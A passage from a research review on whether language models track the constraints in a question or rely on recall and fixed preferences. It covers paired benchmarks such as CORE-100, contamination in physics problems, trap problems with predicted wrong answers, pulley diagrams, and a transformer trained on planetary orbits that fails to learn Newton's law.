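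The models do better in the table than the car wash story would suggest. Even Llama 4 Scout has a selectivity of 0.41, well above the zero that a fixed preference would produce. The constraint strongly affects what all ten models choose, and it affects the best of them about as much as it affects people.

The two kinds of error also have different patterns. The models mostly missed presence constraints, which they respected in 73% of responses, compared with 92% or more for each of the other kinds. False alarms occurred at similar rates for every kind of constraint, between 19% and 28%. Models seem to have a mild tendency to choose the more laborious option and, separately, a particular difficulty with where things have to be. For example, GPT-OSS-120B respected presence constraints in only 48% of its CORE-100 responses, even though it favoured driving on every phrasing of the car wash question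 when Li and colleagues compared probabilities.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the only model above the human figure of 0.867, and its lead of 0.009 amounts to about one pair in a hundred. Li and colleagues point out that the human figure is too high, because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep. The selection rule alone guaranteed the annotators a selectivity of at least 0.6. New annotators would probably score somewhat lower, and a few more models might then match them.

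DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on CORE-100 is probably not a general measure of common sense. The same model avoided only 14.4% of the traps in SaliTrap, Wu and colleagues' set of impossible errands. A strong model had already failed SaliTrap's questions, and to answer them correctly, a model has to object to the user's plan without being prompted. In CORE-100, a model only has to pick the better of two options, one of which is always workable.

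Li and colleagues acknowledge that this forced choice is narrower than ordinary advice, in which a model could ask what the user plans to carry. They also stress that their evidence is entirely behavioural. Selectivity shows that an answer depends on the constraint, but a model could be selective by representing the errand or by relying on many associations between couches and vans. All the questions are in English, and a language model (Claude) drafted them, although neither of the two Claude models tested ranked first. The models in the table are several months old, so the newest systems may do better.

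Contamination is less of a worry with paired questions than with a single famous question. A model that had memorized "drive" as the answer to the car wash question would do better on similar Active questions. But if it gave the same answer to their Removed partners, it would get those wrong, which would cancel the gain.

### Prompts that seem to help

Instructions that improve answers to the car wash question may do so only by making a model more cautious. Jo's tests of the STAR steps could not rule this out, because "walk" was never the right answer. Wu and colleagues tried three instructions on SaliTrap: to verify first that the task is feasible, to write an explicit verdict on feasibility before proceeding, and to remember that the premise might be impossible. All three substantially increased the share of traps that models avoided. The general instruction to verify feasibility helped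 most and the required verdict least, perhaps because models wrote the verdict as a formality and then carried on with the task. But every SaliTrap question is a trap, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. The gains therefore don't show whether the instructions made models better at recognizing traps or just more likely to object to any question.

Li and colleagues tested three instructions on both versions of every CORE-100 pair: think step by step, list the conditions necessary for the goal, and break the goal down into steps or resources. They preregistered 12 comparisons, one for each instruction with each of four models. After correction for the number of tests, only one comparison showed a reliable gain in selectivity, an increase of 0.041 when DeepSeek R1 was told to break down the goal. Six of the 12 estimates were negative.

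An instruction can harm a model's performance in ways that ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions raised its accuracy on Active questions by only 0.4 points but increased its false alarms by 4.9 points. Li and colleagues also tested a fourth instruction, to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable. They kept it out of the preregistered set because it gives away the contrast they were measuring. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1's false alarms rose by 31 points and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, while its accuracy on Active questions barely changed.

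On HOB, the instruction to list conditions raised the share of prompts that Llama 4 Scout got right on all ten tries from 51.2% to 57.8%. That combined figure doesn't show that the gain came from the rewrites without a constraint, where the share rose from 28.4% to 58.2%. On the prompts with a constraint, which the instruction was meant to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues describe this as a prompt that made the model worse at noticing the constraint. That description is fair, but the model may still be better overall, because it gained thirty points on one kind of question and lost ten on the other.

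These results are a reason not to trust a prompt that has been tested only on trick questions. Instructions might still help, since Li and colleagues tried only one wording of each on four models, two of which already missed few constraints. Stating the constraint did help the models that missed it most often. It raised accuracy on Active questions by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with adding a clause of similar length that didn't state the constraint.

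### Graders that enforce the constraint everywhere

Researchers often have one language model grade another's answers, and the grader can make the same mistake as the model it is grading. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 responses to CORE-100 questions, already knowing which option the answering model had chosen in each. In one arrangement, the grader saw only the question, the correct answer and the response, and it graded all 480 correctly.

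In the other arrangement, the grader also saw a note about the scenario's constraint, such as that a drive-through requires a vehicle. The note was the same for both versions of a pair. The grader still correctly graded all 360 responses to questions in which the constraint applied. But it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers wrong on questions in which the constraint didn't apply.

With such a grader, a model that responded perfectly to the change in the facts would appear to fail nearly every Removed question. The grader also rejected all 24 incorrect answers to those questions, so its grades barely distinguished models that had set the constraint aside from models that hadn't. This is easy to fix for forced choices, because a simple program can check which option the model picked. For open-ended advice, a separate note for each version should avoid the problem.

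### Paired tests of faulty requests

A test of whether models notice false or missing premises also needs sound requests for comparison. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) used real questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which presuppose something untrue. When told to check the premises first, a small model challenged sound and false ones alike, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Wagner then gave the instruction only when a linear probe of the model's internal activity suggested a false premise. False challenges fell sharply, and the model still corrected false premises. This suggests the model had information about the premises that it was not using in its answers.

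Without such an instruction, models miss many faulty premises. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) contains pairs of requests, one sound and one faulty, for recommendations of films, books, news, local businesses and sports goods. A faulty request might ask for a book with type larger than 12 points when the catalogue doesn't list type sizes. On average, the 11 models tested noticed the problem in 51.5% of the faulty requests, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, noticed it in 60.0%. These scores cover only the faulty requests, so they don't measure how often the same models would object to a sound one.

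Tracking also requires that an answer stay the same when nothing relevant changes, and testing this takes paired questions too. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on ordering problems, in which a chain of statements about who is in front of whom settles a question about the two ends. Each problem is presented in two equivalent ways. GPT-5-mini got 70% right in one presentation and 72% in the other, but in 33% of the pairs it got only one of the two right. The averages were close because the two kinds of mismatch were almost equally common.

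The same approach works with pictures. *VisualFLIP* (2026) sets out a procedure for finding the smallest edit to an image that changes the right answer, such as a change in the number or position of objects, and lists everything in the image that must stay the same.

### A melting ice cube in two liquids

The following pair of questions was invented for this report as an illustration. A freshwater ice cube floats in a glass of fresh water. After it melts, has the water level risen, fallen or stayed the same? The second question is the same, except that the glass holds salt water.

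By Archimedes' principle, a floating object displaces liquid equal to its own weight. Ice of mass $m$ floating in a liquid of density $\rho_L$ therefore takes up a volume $m/\rho_L$ below the surface. Once melted, it is fresh water with a volume of $m/\rho_W$, where $\rho_W$ is the density of fresh water. If we ignore small effects of temperature and mixing, the volume that determines the level changes by

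$$\Delta V = m\left(\frac{1}{\rho_W} - \frac{1}{\rho_L}\right)$$

In fresh water, the meltwater has the same density as the water around it, so the level stays the same. Seawater is denser, at about 1.025 grams per cubic centimetre. A 100-gram ice cube displaces 97.6 cubic centimetres of seawater but melts into 100 cubic centimetres of water, so the level in a glass with a cross-section of 40 square centimetres rises by about 0.6 millimetres.

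The fresh water question and its answer appear in many textbooks and quizzes. A model that relied on recalling that answer would give it both times. A model with a fixed preference for "rises", perhaps because so much writing connects melting ice with rising seas, would answer "rises" both times.

| How the model answers | Fresh water | Salt water | Share of "rises" in salt water minus share in fresh |
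|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the classic puzzle | stays the same (right) | stays the same (wrong) | 0 |
| Fixed preference for "rises" | rises (wrong) | rises (right) | 0 |
| Tracking the densities | stays the same (right) | rises (right) | 1 |

Both questions are needed because tracking gives the same answer as recall for fresh water and the same answer as the fixed preference for salt water. The last column is selectivity, with "rises" in place of the constraint-respecting answer.

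Seawater is a rather poor choice for the second glass, because a rise of 0.6 millimetres is so small that a sensible person might call the level unchanged. Dead Sea water would be better. Its density is about 1.24, so the same ice cube would raise the level by about 5 millimetres.

A model could still pass by associating salt with "rises". Another version of the question would expose this by floating a cube frozen from the same salt water, with all its salt, in the rest of that water. The meltwater then has the same density as the liquid around it, so the level stays the same, although the question mentions salt twice. A further version replaces the salt water with vegetable oil, which is only just dense enough for ice to float in. If the oil has a density of 0.92, 100 grams of ice displaces 108.7 cubic centimetres of oil but melts into only 100 cubic centimetres of water, so the level falls.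 The formula gives "falls", while the classic answer and the association with salt do not.

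## Physics problems with one condition changed

A model can answer many well-known physics questions from recall, such as the one about the ice cube in fresh water. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Textbook problems are especially prone to contamination because solutions manuals, lecture notes and student forums repeat them with full working. A model might be able to solve a contaminated problem without having seen it, but we can't tell from its score whether it solved the problem or recalled the answer.

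### How researchers detect and avoid contamination

The most direct way to check whether a test question was in the training data is an overlap search, which finds long runs of words that the two share. Only people with access to the data can run one, and for most leading models that means the developer. The search also misses translations and rewordings. For example, a pendulum problem rewritten to be about a child on a swing may have the same answer as the original but share no long run of words with it.

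Testers can instead use questions the model is unlikely to have seen. GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 school maths problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) notes that other researchers wrote GSM1K to match GSM8K's style and difficulty but kept it private. If a model does much better on the public set than on the private one, contamination is the likely reason. However, outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes. Testers can also use questions published after the model's training ended, such as this year's exam papers, but only until the next model comes out, and only if the model can't search the web.

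The pattern of a model's answers can also suggest contamination. In May 2024 a research group published a riddle now known as the Alice in Wonderland problem. Suppose Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does each brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. Most models of the time did badly, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, was right nearly every time. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) report that its accuracy collapsed on a very similar problem, with both Alice and a brother called Bob, that they had not published before the model's release.

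The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the published riddle to test whether contamination could produce this pattern. Its accuracy on that riddle rose from near zero to near 100%, but it still did badly on the version with Bob. This makes contamination a plausible explanation for Claude's results, though somewhat less likely because the riddle had been public for only about a month.

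### New names and numbers

An easier remedy is to change the details of a known problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. The solution steps stay the same, but a recalled answer is now wrong. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered their scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning for themselves.

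That conclusion was too broad. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, showed a negligible drop. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in about half of those eight.

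Mirzadeh and colleagues got a more striking result by adding an irrelevant clause to word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The small kiwis still count, so he has 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted five and answered 185. Clauses like this lowered the accuracy of every model tested, by more than 65% in the worst case.

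The stray number seems to cause much of this harm. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compares misleading clauses with neutral filler. Filler that contained a number caused half to two thirds as much harm as a misleading clause, and filler without a number caused no detectable harm.

Later models resist distraction better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which uses the same 100 problems, found that irrelevant text caused a collapse in GPT-4o mini but not in o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. But *DAGGER* (2026) reports that small open reasoning models lost 14 to 20 percentage points when Bengali maths problems included distracting details.

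Results on the Alice riddle are similar. GPT-4 was right nearly always or almost never, depending only on how many brothers and sisters Alice had, although it had no trouble counting the girls in the family. On a version about friends instead of siblings, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59%, and its accuracy still varied widely with the numbers in the problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% on that version and two harder ones, with little variation.

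All of these models are at least a year old. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on models from 2026, which found almost no effect from changing numbers. The researchers collected 436 problems from 13 textbooks, mostly on the physics and chemistry of the atmosphere, and made 1,730 versions with new numbers. They tested 16 configurations, each a model with its extended reasoning either on or off. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no configuration did significantly worse on the new versions, though the test could have missed a difference of less than about two points. They also searched the wrong answers for the original problem's answer, a sign of recall. On 12 problems, at least two models had solved the original and then repeated its answer after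 the numbers changed.

Changing the numbers in a physics problem reveals whether a model is recalling the answer, but not whether it is recalling the method, because the method still works. To detect a recalled method, the tester has to change a condition the method depends on.

### Traps with a predicted wrong answer

Ran and colleagues also built 67 traps, each from a different one of their textbook problems. In each, they changed one detail so that the usual method for the original problem would give a specific wrong answer. Some traps came from problems that several strong models had already got wrong in the same way, and others came from altering a definition, a direction or the range of conditions. GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the traps, a model from another developer vetted them, and people checked the physics of all 67.

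Each trap had to have exactly one defensible answer and include all the information needed to find it. Ran and colleagues also wrote a program that applied the wrong method, to calculate the predicted wrong answer before testing any model. This answer differed from the right one by at least 13%, and typically by 65%. The models had to answer by writing a short program, which the researchers ran. They counted a model as caught by a trap only if every value it returned was within 2% of the predicted wrong answer.

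Nine configurations attempted each trap three times. The table shows how often they solved each of the six families.

| Trap family | What goes wrong with the usual method | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Regime boundary | It relies on an approximation that no longer holds | 42% |
| Geometry | It leaves out a geometric detail that now matters | 63% |
| Sign and direction | It keeps the original sign after a direction has changed | 78% |
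| Formula selection | It uses a formula for a different situation | 82% |
| Definition | It gives a quantity similar to the requested one | 86% |
| Averaging | It averages in the wrong way or uses the wrong average | 87% |

Some of the edits were tiny. One trap changed "east wind", which in meteorology means a wind from the east, to "eastward wind", which blows toward the east. This reverses the sign of the answer. The models got it right in 19 of 27 attempts. In the other eight, they gave the right number with the wrong sign, as predicted.

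These percentages pool strong and weak models. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved about 96% of the traps. The small model Qwen-3.5-9B, with reasoning off, solved 57%. A weak model may fail a trap because it can't do the original problem, so Ran and colleagues also calculated failure rates on only the traps whose originals the model had solved. These rates were 3% for the two best configurations and 36% for the worst. Turning reasoning on lowered the rate for every model tested with and without it, from 21% to 6% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example.

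The 3% is probably too low, because traps that no frontier model could solve were left out.

### Two balls that should just miss

The regime-boundary trap question that the most models got wrong involves two balls, each 4 centimetres across, on a frictionless horizontal surface at 43 degrees north, with their centres 8 centimetres apart. They start out straight towards each other at equal speeds, and the model must find the speed at which they just miss.

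The balls can miss each other because the Earth rotates. In the northern hemisphere, the Coriolis effect deflects moving objects to their right, so balls travelling in opposite directions veer to opposite sides. Slower balls have more time to veer, so they miss only up to a certain speed.

A ball moving at speed $v$ has a sideways acceleration $fv$, where $f$ depends on the latitude and is about $9.95 \times 10^{-5}$ per second here. The usual method assumes that the paths barely bend. Each ball covers half the separation $S$ in a time $S/2v$, and in that time it drifts sideways by

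$$\frac{1}{2} f v \left(\frac{S}{2v}\right)^2 = \frac{fS^2}{8v}$$

The balls drift apart by twice this distance. If that equals one diameter $d$, they just miss, which gives

$$v_{\text{usual}} = \frac{fS^2}{4d}$$

The result for this problem is about $3.98 \times 10^{-6}$ metres per second, or four thousandths of a millimetre per second. At that speed a ball takes 2.8 hours to cover 4 centimetres. In that time the Coriolis effect turns its direction of travel by about 57 degrees, so the assumption that the paths barely bend is badly wrong.

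The correct method treats each path as an arc of a circle. Seen from one ball, the other moves on a circle of radius $2v/f$, and the closest their centres come is

$$\sqrt{S^2 + \left(\frac{2v}{f}\right)^2} - \frac{2v}{f}$$

If we set this equal to $d$ and solve for the speed, we get

$$v_{\text{exact}} = \frac{f(S^2 - d^2)}{4d} = v_{\text{usual}}\left(1 - \frac{d^2}{S^2}\right)$$

For balls a hundred diameters apart, the correction in brackets is 0.9999, and the usual method is almost exact. In the trap problem they are only two diameters apart, so the correction is 0.75 and the right answer is about $2.98 \times 10^{-6}$ metres per second. At the speed the usual method gives, the balls would collide, because their centres would come within 3.3 centimetres of each other.

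Only 5 of the 27 attempts were right. Another 18, from seven of the nine configurations, gave the wrong answer that Ran and colleagues had predicted. Those seven configurations used the approximation where it no longer applied. They had solved the original problem, so ignorance of the Coriolis effect can't explain the error.

We can say this because Ran and colleagues predicted the error. They recorded the wrong value beforehand, so they couldn't have fitted an explanation to the errors afterwards. For the two balls, 18 of the 22 wrong answers matched that value. If wrong answers were spread evenly (on a logarithmic scale) over just a factor of ten, fewer than 2% would land that close to it. Another of their problems, which asks for the supersaturation of water vapour in a growing cloud, produced no such pattern. In that problem, 36 of 48 attempts failed, with answers that differed by more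 than 40 powers of ten, and no wrong value other than zero occurred twice. Those models could have gone wrong at any step of a long calculation.

The match shows which method the models used, and that their answer didn't track how large the balls are compared with the distance between them. It doesn't show that the models had no representation of the moving balls, because physicists often use this approximation, and a student who had just done the textbook version might well use it again here.

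Another trap problem, about winds near the North Pole, required the models to allow for the curvature of the Earth. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning on, listed the latitude and the Earth's radius among its program's inputs, said they were "not needed", and did the calculation for a flat surface. This resembles the car wash answers that mentioned bringing the car and then recommended walking.

### Pulleys that transmit no force

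An earlier set of experiments used mechanical drawings to test whether models represent how a machine's parts are connected. The mechanical advantage of a pulley system is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. If a weight hangs from a movable pulley with a section of rope on each side, each section carries half the load, so the mechanical advantage is 2. Adding a pulley that is fixed to the ceiling and only redirects the rope leaves it at 2. Counting pulleys is therefore an unreliable shortcut, although systems with more pulleys usually have a higher mechanical advantage.

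*LLM world models are mental* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025) reports three studies on models released in 2023 and 2024. The models received the drawings as TikZ code, which specifies the position of every rope and pulley, rather than as pictures.

In the first study, four models estimated the mechanical advantage of systems whose true values ranged from 1 to 5. The drawings included redirecting pulleys and parts that were not connected to anything. The models gave the exact value in 23% to 26% of trials, while choosing at random from the five values would give 20%. Their estimates tended to rise with the true value, most clearly for GPT-4o, but the number of pulleys predicted the estimates better than the mechanical advantage did. Details such as the height of the ceiling had almost no influence. The models had apparently learned which features usually matter, without working out what each one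 did.

In the second study, the models couldn't find the answer by counting parts, because each working system was paired with a random jumble of the same parts. Asked which had the greater mechanical advantage, they were right 81% of the time on average. Robertson and Wolff also report an F1 score of 0.8, where F1 combines two kinds of accuracy and 1 is perfect. The models often gave false reasons for their choices. GPT-4, for example, correctly chose a working system but said it did so because that system had more pulleys, though both drawings had three.

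In the third study, Robertson and Wolff replaced the jumbles with systems that looked properly connected but transmitted no force to the weight. They tested only GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, whose average accuracy fell to 51%, about the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o did slightly better, with 55% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.46. But when the two drawings in each pair swapped sides, it was no more likely to be right about the pairs it had got right before, so it was probably guessing too.

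The pulley counting and the failure in the third study suggest that these models represented the parts and their rough layout but not the path of the force. Alternatively, the models may have understood pulleys but been unable to reconstruct the drawing from a list of coordinates, which most people would also struggle to do. A version that described the connections in words would help separate the two explanations. The results are also dated, since none of the four was a reasoning model and the best models of 2026 can do far harder physics.

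### Fifty unpublished research problems

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, solved 49 of the 50 theoretical physics problems. Chandra and colleagues had asked specialists for problems from current research with answers that were easy to check, hard to guess and unpublished. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed a parameter so that the published answer no longer applied, though none of them meant the change to trick the system.

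Some weaker models used published formulas without adapting them to the changed condition. One problem is to find the Page time of a type of black hole, which is roughly when information starts to come out in its radiation. The published calculation is for a spacetime with five dimensions, and the new problem has four. Adapting the calculation took one of the paper's authors about a day. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the paper's formulas and used them without changing the number of dimensions. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the 50 problems, once used starting values from a related paper when the problem specified different ones. When it had no web access and so couldn't look up the paper, it used the right values.

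GPT-6 Astra solved 46 problems without web access. Recall certainly contributed, since many of the problems require formulas that aren't given, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorized much of the physics literature. But the model also had to adapt the formulas to the new conditions and often solve the resulting equations numerically. The final answers were mostly numbers that no one could guess.

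This result is compatible with the trap results, because a solver can see what has changed in a research problem that specifies four dimensions, but gets no warning in the two-ball question that the usual approximation fails. The trap tests did not include GPT-6 Astra. With web access, it failed only one research problem, which no model solved and which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Without web access, it missed three more and wrongly declared two of those impossible to solve.

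Chandra and colleagues can't rule out contamination completely, because some of the specialists had used AI tools while preparing their solutions. The best evidence against it comes from the specialists' mistakes. GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several more problems wrong. When the specialists rechecked them, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected answer matched the model's. If the model had been recalling leaked solutions, it would have repeated the errors.

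## Planetary orbits predicted without the law of gravity

GPT-6 Astra's training text contains the laws of physics, so its results don't show whether a network could find such a law on its own. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by training a network to predict planetary orbits and then checking whether it had learned the law of gravity. Planets suit this test because astronomers could predict their paths for decades before anyone knew that law.

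### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse, with the Sun at one of its two focal points. If the Sun is at the origin of a map, every point on such an ellipse satisfies

$$r = p - e_x x - e_y y$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the planet's coordinates, $r$ is its distance from the Sun, and $p$, $e_x$ and $e_y$ are numbers that fix the size, shape and direction of the ellipse. Three observed positions give three equations, enough to find these numbers and draw the whole path. Kepler also found that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, which gives the planet's speed along the path.

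This method gives excellent predictions, but it doesn't explain why planets move on ellipses, and it is no help with tides or cannonballs. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation covers all of these. The Sun and a planet attract each other with a force

$$F = G\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ is the planet's mass, $m_2$ is the Sun's mass and $G$ is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. Dividing by $m_1$ gives the planet's acceleration, $Gm_2/r^2$, which is the same for light and heavy planets. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the planet's next position follows from its last two:

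$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{next}} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_{\text{now}} - \mathbf{r}_{\text{previous}} - \frac{G m_2 (\Delta t)^2}{r^3}\,\mathbf{r}_{\text{now}}$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends it towards the Sun. Repeating this step many times traces out Kepler's ellipse. The two methods therefore predict the same positions, so a network that predicts orbits well could be using either of them, or something else.

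### A transformer trained only on orbits

The network in the main experiment is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but it has only 109 million adjustable numbers and its training data contained no text. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the star and planets either every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated the bins as tokens. The transformer then learned to predict the next position the way a language model learns to predict the next word.

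The transformer predicted orbits well in solar systems it had not seen, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. A high value is easy to get here because planets don't move far in one step. If variation is measured around each orbit's average position, repeating the planet's last position would score about 0.998. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this method's when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

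### How the inductive bias probe works

Vafa and colleagues tested what the transformer had learned by giving it a new task and looking at how it generalized. Many rules fit any small set of examples, and a learning system's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to adopt. A physicist who knew some unfamiliar quantity for a few planets would try to relate it to their masses, positions and velocities. In Newtonian mechanics these make up the state, which determines how the system will move next. If the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should also generalize from the state.

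The simplest version of the test, which they call an inductive bias probe, applies when there are a limited number of possible states:

1. Choose a candidate world model, which assigns a state $\phi(x)$ to every input $x$.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and collect a small set of inputs with their labels.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this set, which means continuing its training on the new task.
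4. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
5. Repeat with new random labels, starting again from the original network.

If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the prediction for input $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, two probabilities summarize the results:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

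R-IB measures how often two inputs in the same state get the same answer. D-IB measures how often two inputs in different states get different answers. They correspond to the two requirements for tracking.

Suppose A is a short record of a planet's positions, B is a longer record that ends in the same state, and C is as long as B but ends in a different state. The table shows what three imaginary learners would predict after each of four rounds of fine-tuning.

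| Learner | A | B | C | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by the state | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Goes by the record's length | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always answers 1 | all 1s | all 1s | all 1s | 1 | 0 |

The learner that uses length gives A and B the same answer in only two of the four rounds, so its R-IB is 0.5. It never distinguishes B from C, and it distinguishes A from C half the time, so its D-IB is 0.25. A learner that always answers 1 would get a perfect R-IB, so the probe needs both scores. Even the learner that uses the state has a D-IB of only 0.5, because two states get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that a perfect score is 1.

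They used these two scores for the board game Othello and for movement along a line. The state of an orbit varies continuously, so for the planets they replaced the random labels with random linear functions of the state, and used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. They measured the distance between two predictions instead of checking whether the predictions were equal. They compared these distances with those of an oracle, a simple model given the true state as input.

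The transformer's distances did not match the oracle's, as they would have if it had generalized from the Newtonian state. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the transformer could predict force. They fine-tuned it on the eight planets of our solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the recorded positions, and had it predict the force at the rest. The correct force always points at the Sun and grows stronger as the planet approaches. The transformer predicted the forces poorly. An oracle that looked up the two most similar states among the examples predicted the forces well, so the examples contained enough information.

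To see what law the predictions implied, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits the data. The formula could add and multiply the two masses and the distance, and could include reciprocals, exponentials, sines and cosines. They ran the search five times, each on a different sample of 1,000 predictions.

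| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos\left(\sin\left(\frac{0.48}{m_1}\right)\right)$ |
| 4 | $\sin\left(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\right)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

These formulas make no physical sense. Only two of them involve the distance, and none involves both masses. When the researchers applied the same search to the oracle's predictions, it found $m_1m_2/r^2$ all five times.

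Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All the predictions came from one fine-tuned network, so this doesn't mean that the network contains five laws. When predictions don't follow any simple formula, the search fits whatever patterns happen to be in the sample, and those change from one sample to the next. The table is good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but it is weak evidence of what they follow instead.

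The force on a planet depends on its mass, but its orbit gives almost no information about that mass, since light and heavy planets follow the same orbit. This could make the task impossible. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two true force values from every solar system in the test. Since the masses in a system don't change, the transformer then only had to work out the effect of distance. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of mass entirely.

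They trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies visibly move, and the lighter one moves more, so their paths show which is heavier and by how much. The search then gave $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which is still wrong, though the force at least weakens with distance.

### Chatbots asked to fill in missing forces

In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues describe a smaller experiment with three language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike the transformer, these models had been trained on a great deal of text about gravity. Each model received a planet's coordinates at 450 times in each of five solar systems and had to produce a number for each time, 2,250 in all. Ten of the 450 rows for each system also gave the true strength of the force. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting the Sun but called the forces only "outcomes".

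Most of the predictions were poor. An earlier version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) gives the formulas that symbolic regression found in them: $F \propto m_1$ for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and $F \propto 1/(m_2 - 0.50)$ for Claude Sonnet 4. None of these formulas depends on distance.

A solver who guessed that the outcomes were gravitational forces could have filled in the whole table from a single known value. In the example prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is $2.908 \times 10^{-5}$, which makes $r^2$ about 728.3. In the last row it is at (−20.28, −15.66), so $r^2$ is about 656.5. Multiplying the known outcome by 728.3/656.5 gives a missing value of about $3.23 \times 10^{-5}$.

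This experiment is much weaker evidence than the one with the transformer. The force in some of the systems varied by only about a tenth, so a model that wrote nearly the same number in every row would be close to right. The differences between systems would then make its answers appear to depend only on mass. With only five systems, the search also had data on very few masses. Newton's law was surely in the models' training text, but they apparently did not recognize that it applied here. All three models date from the first half of 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

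### Seven thousand unrelated bins

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the transformer's failure to the bins. A network represents each token by a list of numbers that starts out random, so at first the lists for two neighbouring bins are no more alike than the lists for two bins on opposite sides of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

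Vafa and colleagues had released their trained transformer, so Liu and colleagues could check how well it had learned the bins' positions. A linear probe predicted each bin's true position from its list of numbers with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. When Liu and colleagues used the probe to redraw a circular orbit, the circle broke up into four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network with such a poor map can't work out distances accurately, and so can't work out gravity.

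Using fewer bins would help. In experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error of the map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ is the number of bins. Halving the number of bins cuts the error by about 60%. However, wider bins also make predictions less precise.

The argument about the map is inconclusive because the probe examined only the numbers that represent the transformer's input. The transformer predicted positions very accurately, so its later layers must have represented them, even if a linear probe could not find them in the input.

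Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, without bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. This seems to be because small errors build up when the network predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the Sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network less sensitive to such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, the networks without bins predicted orbits better than those with bins, whatever the amount of training data.

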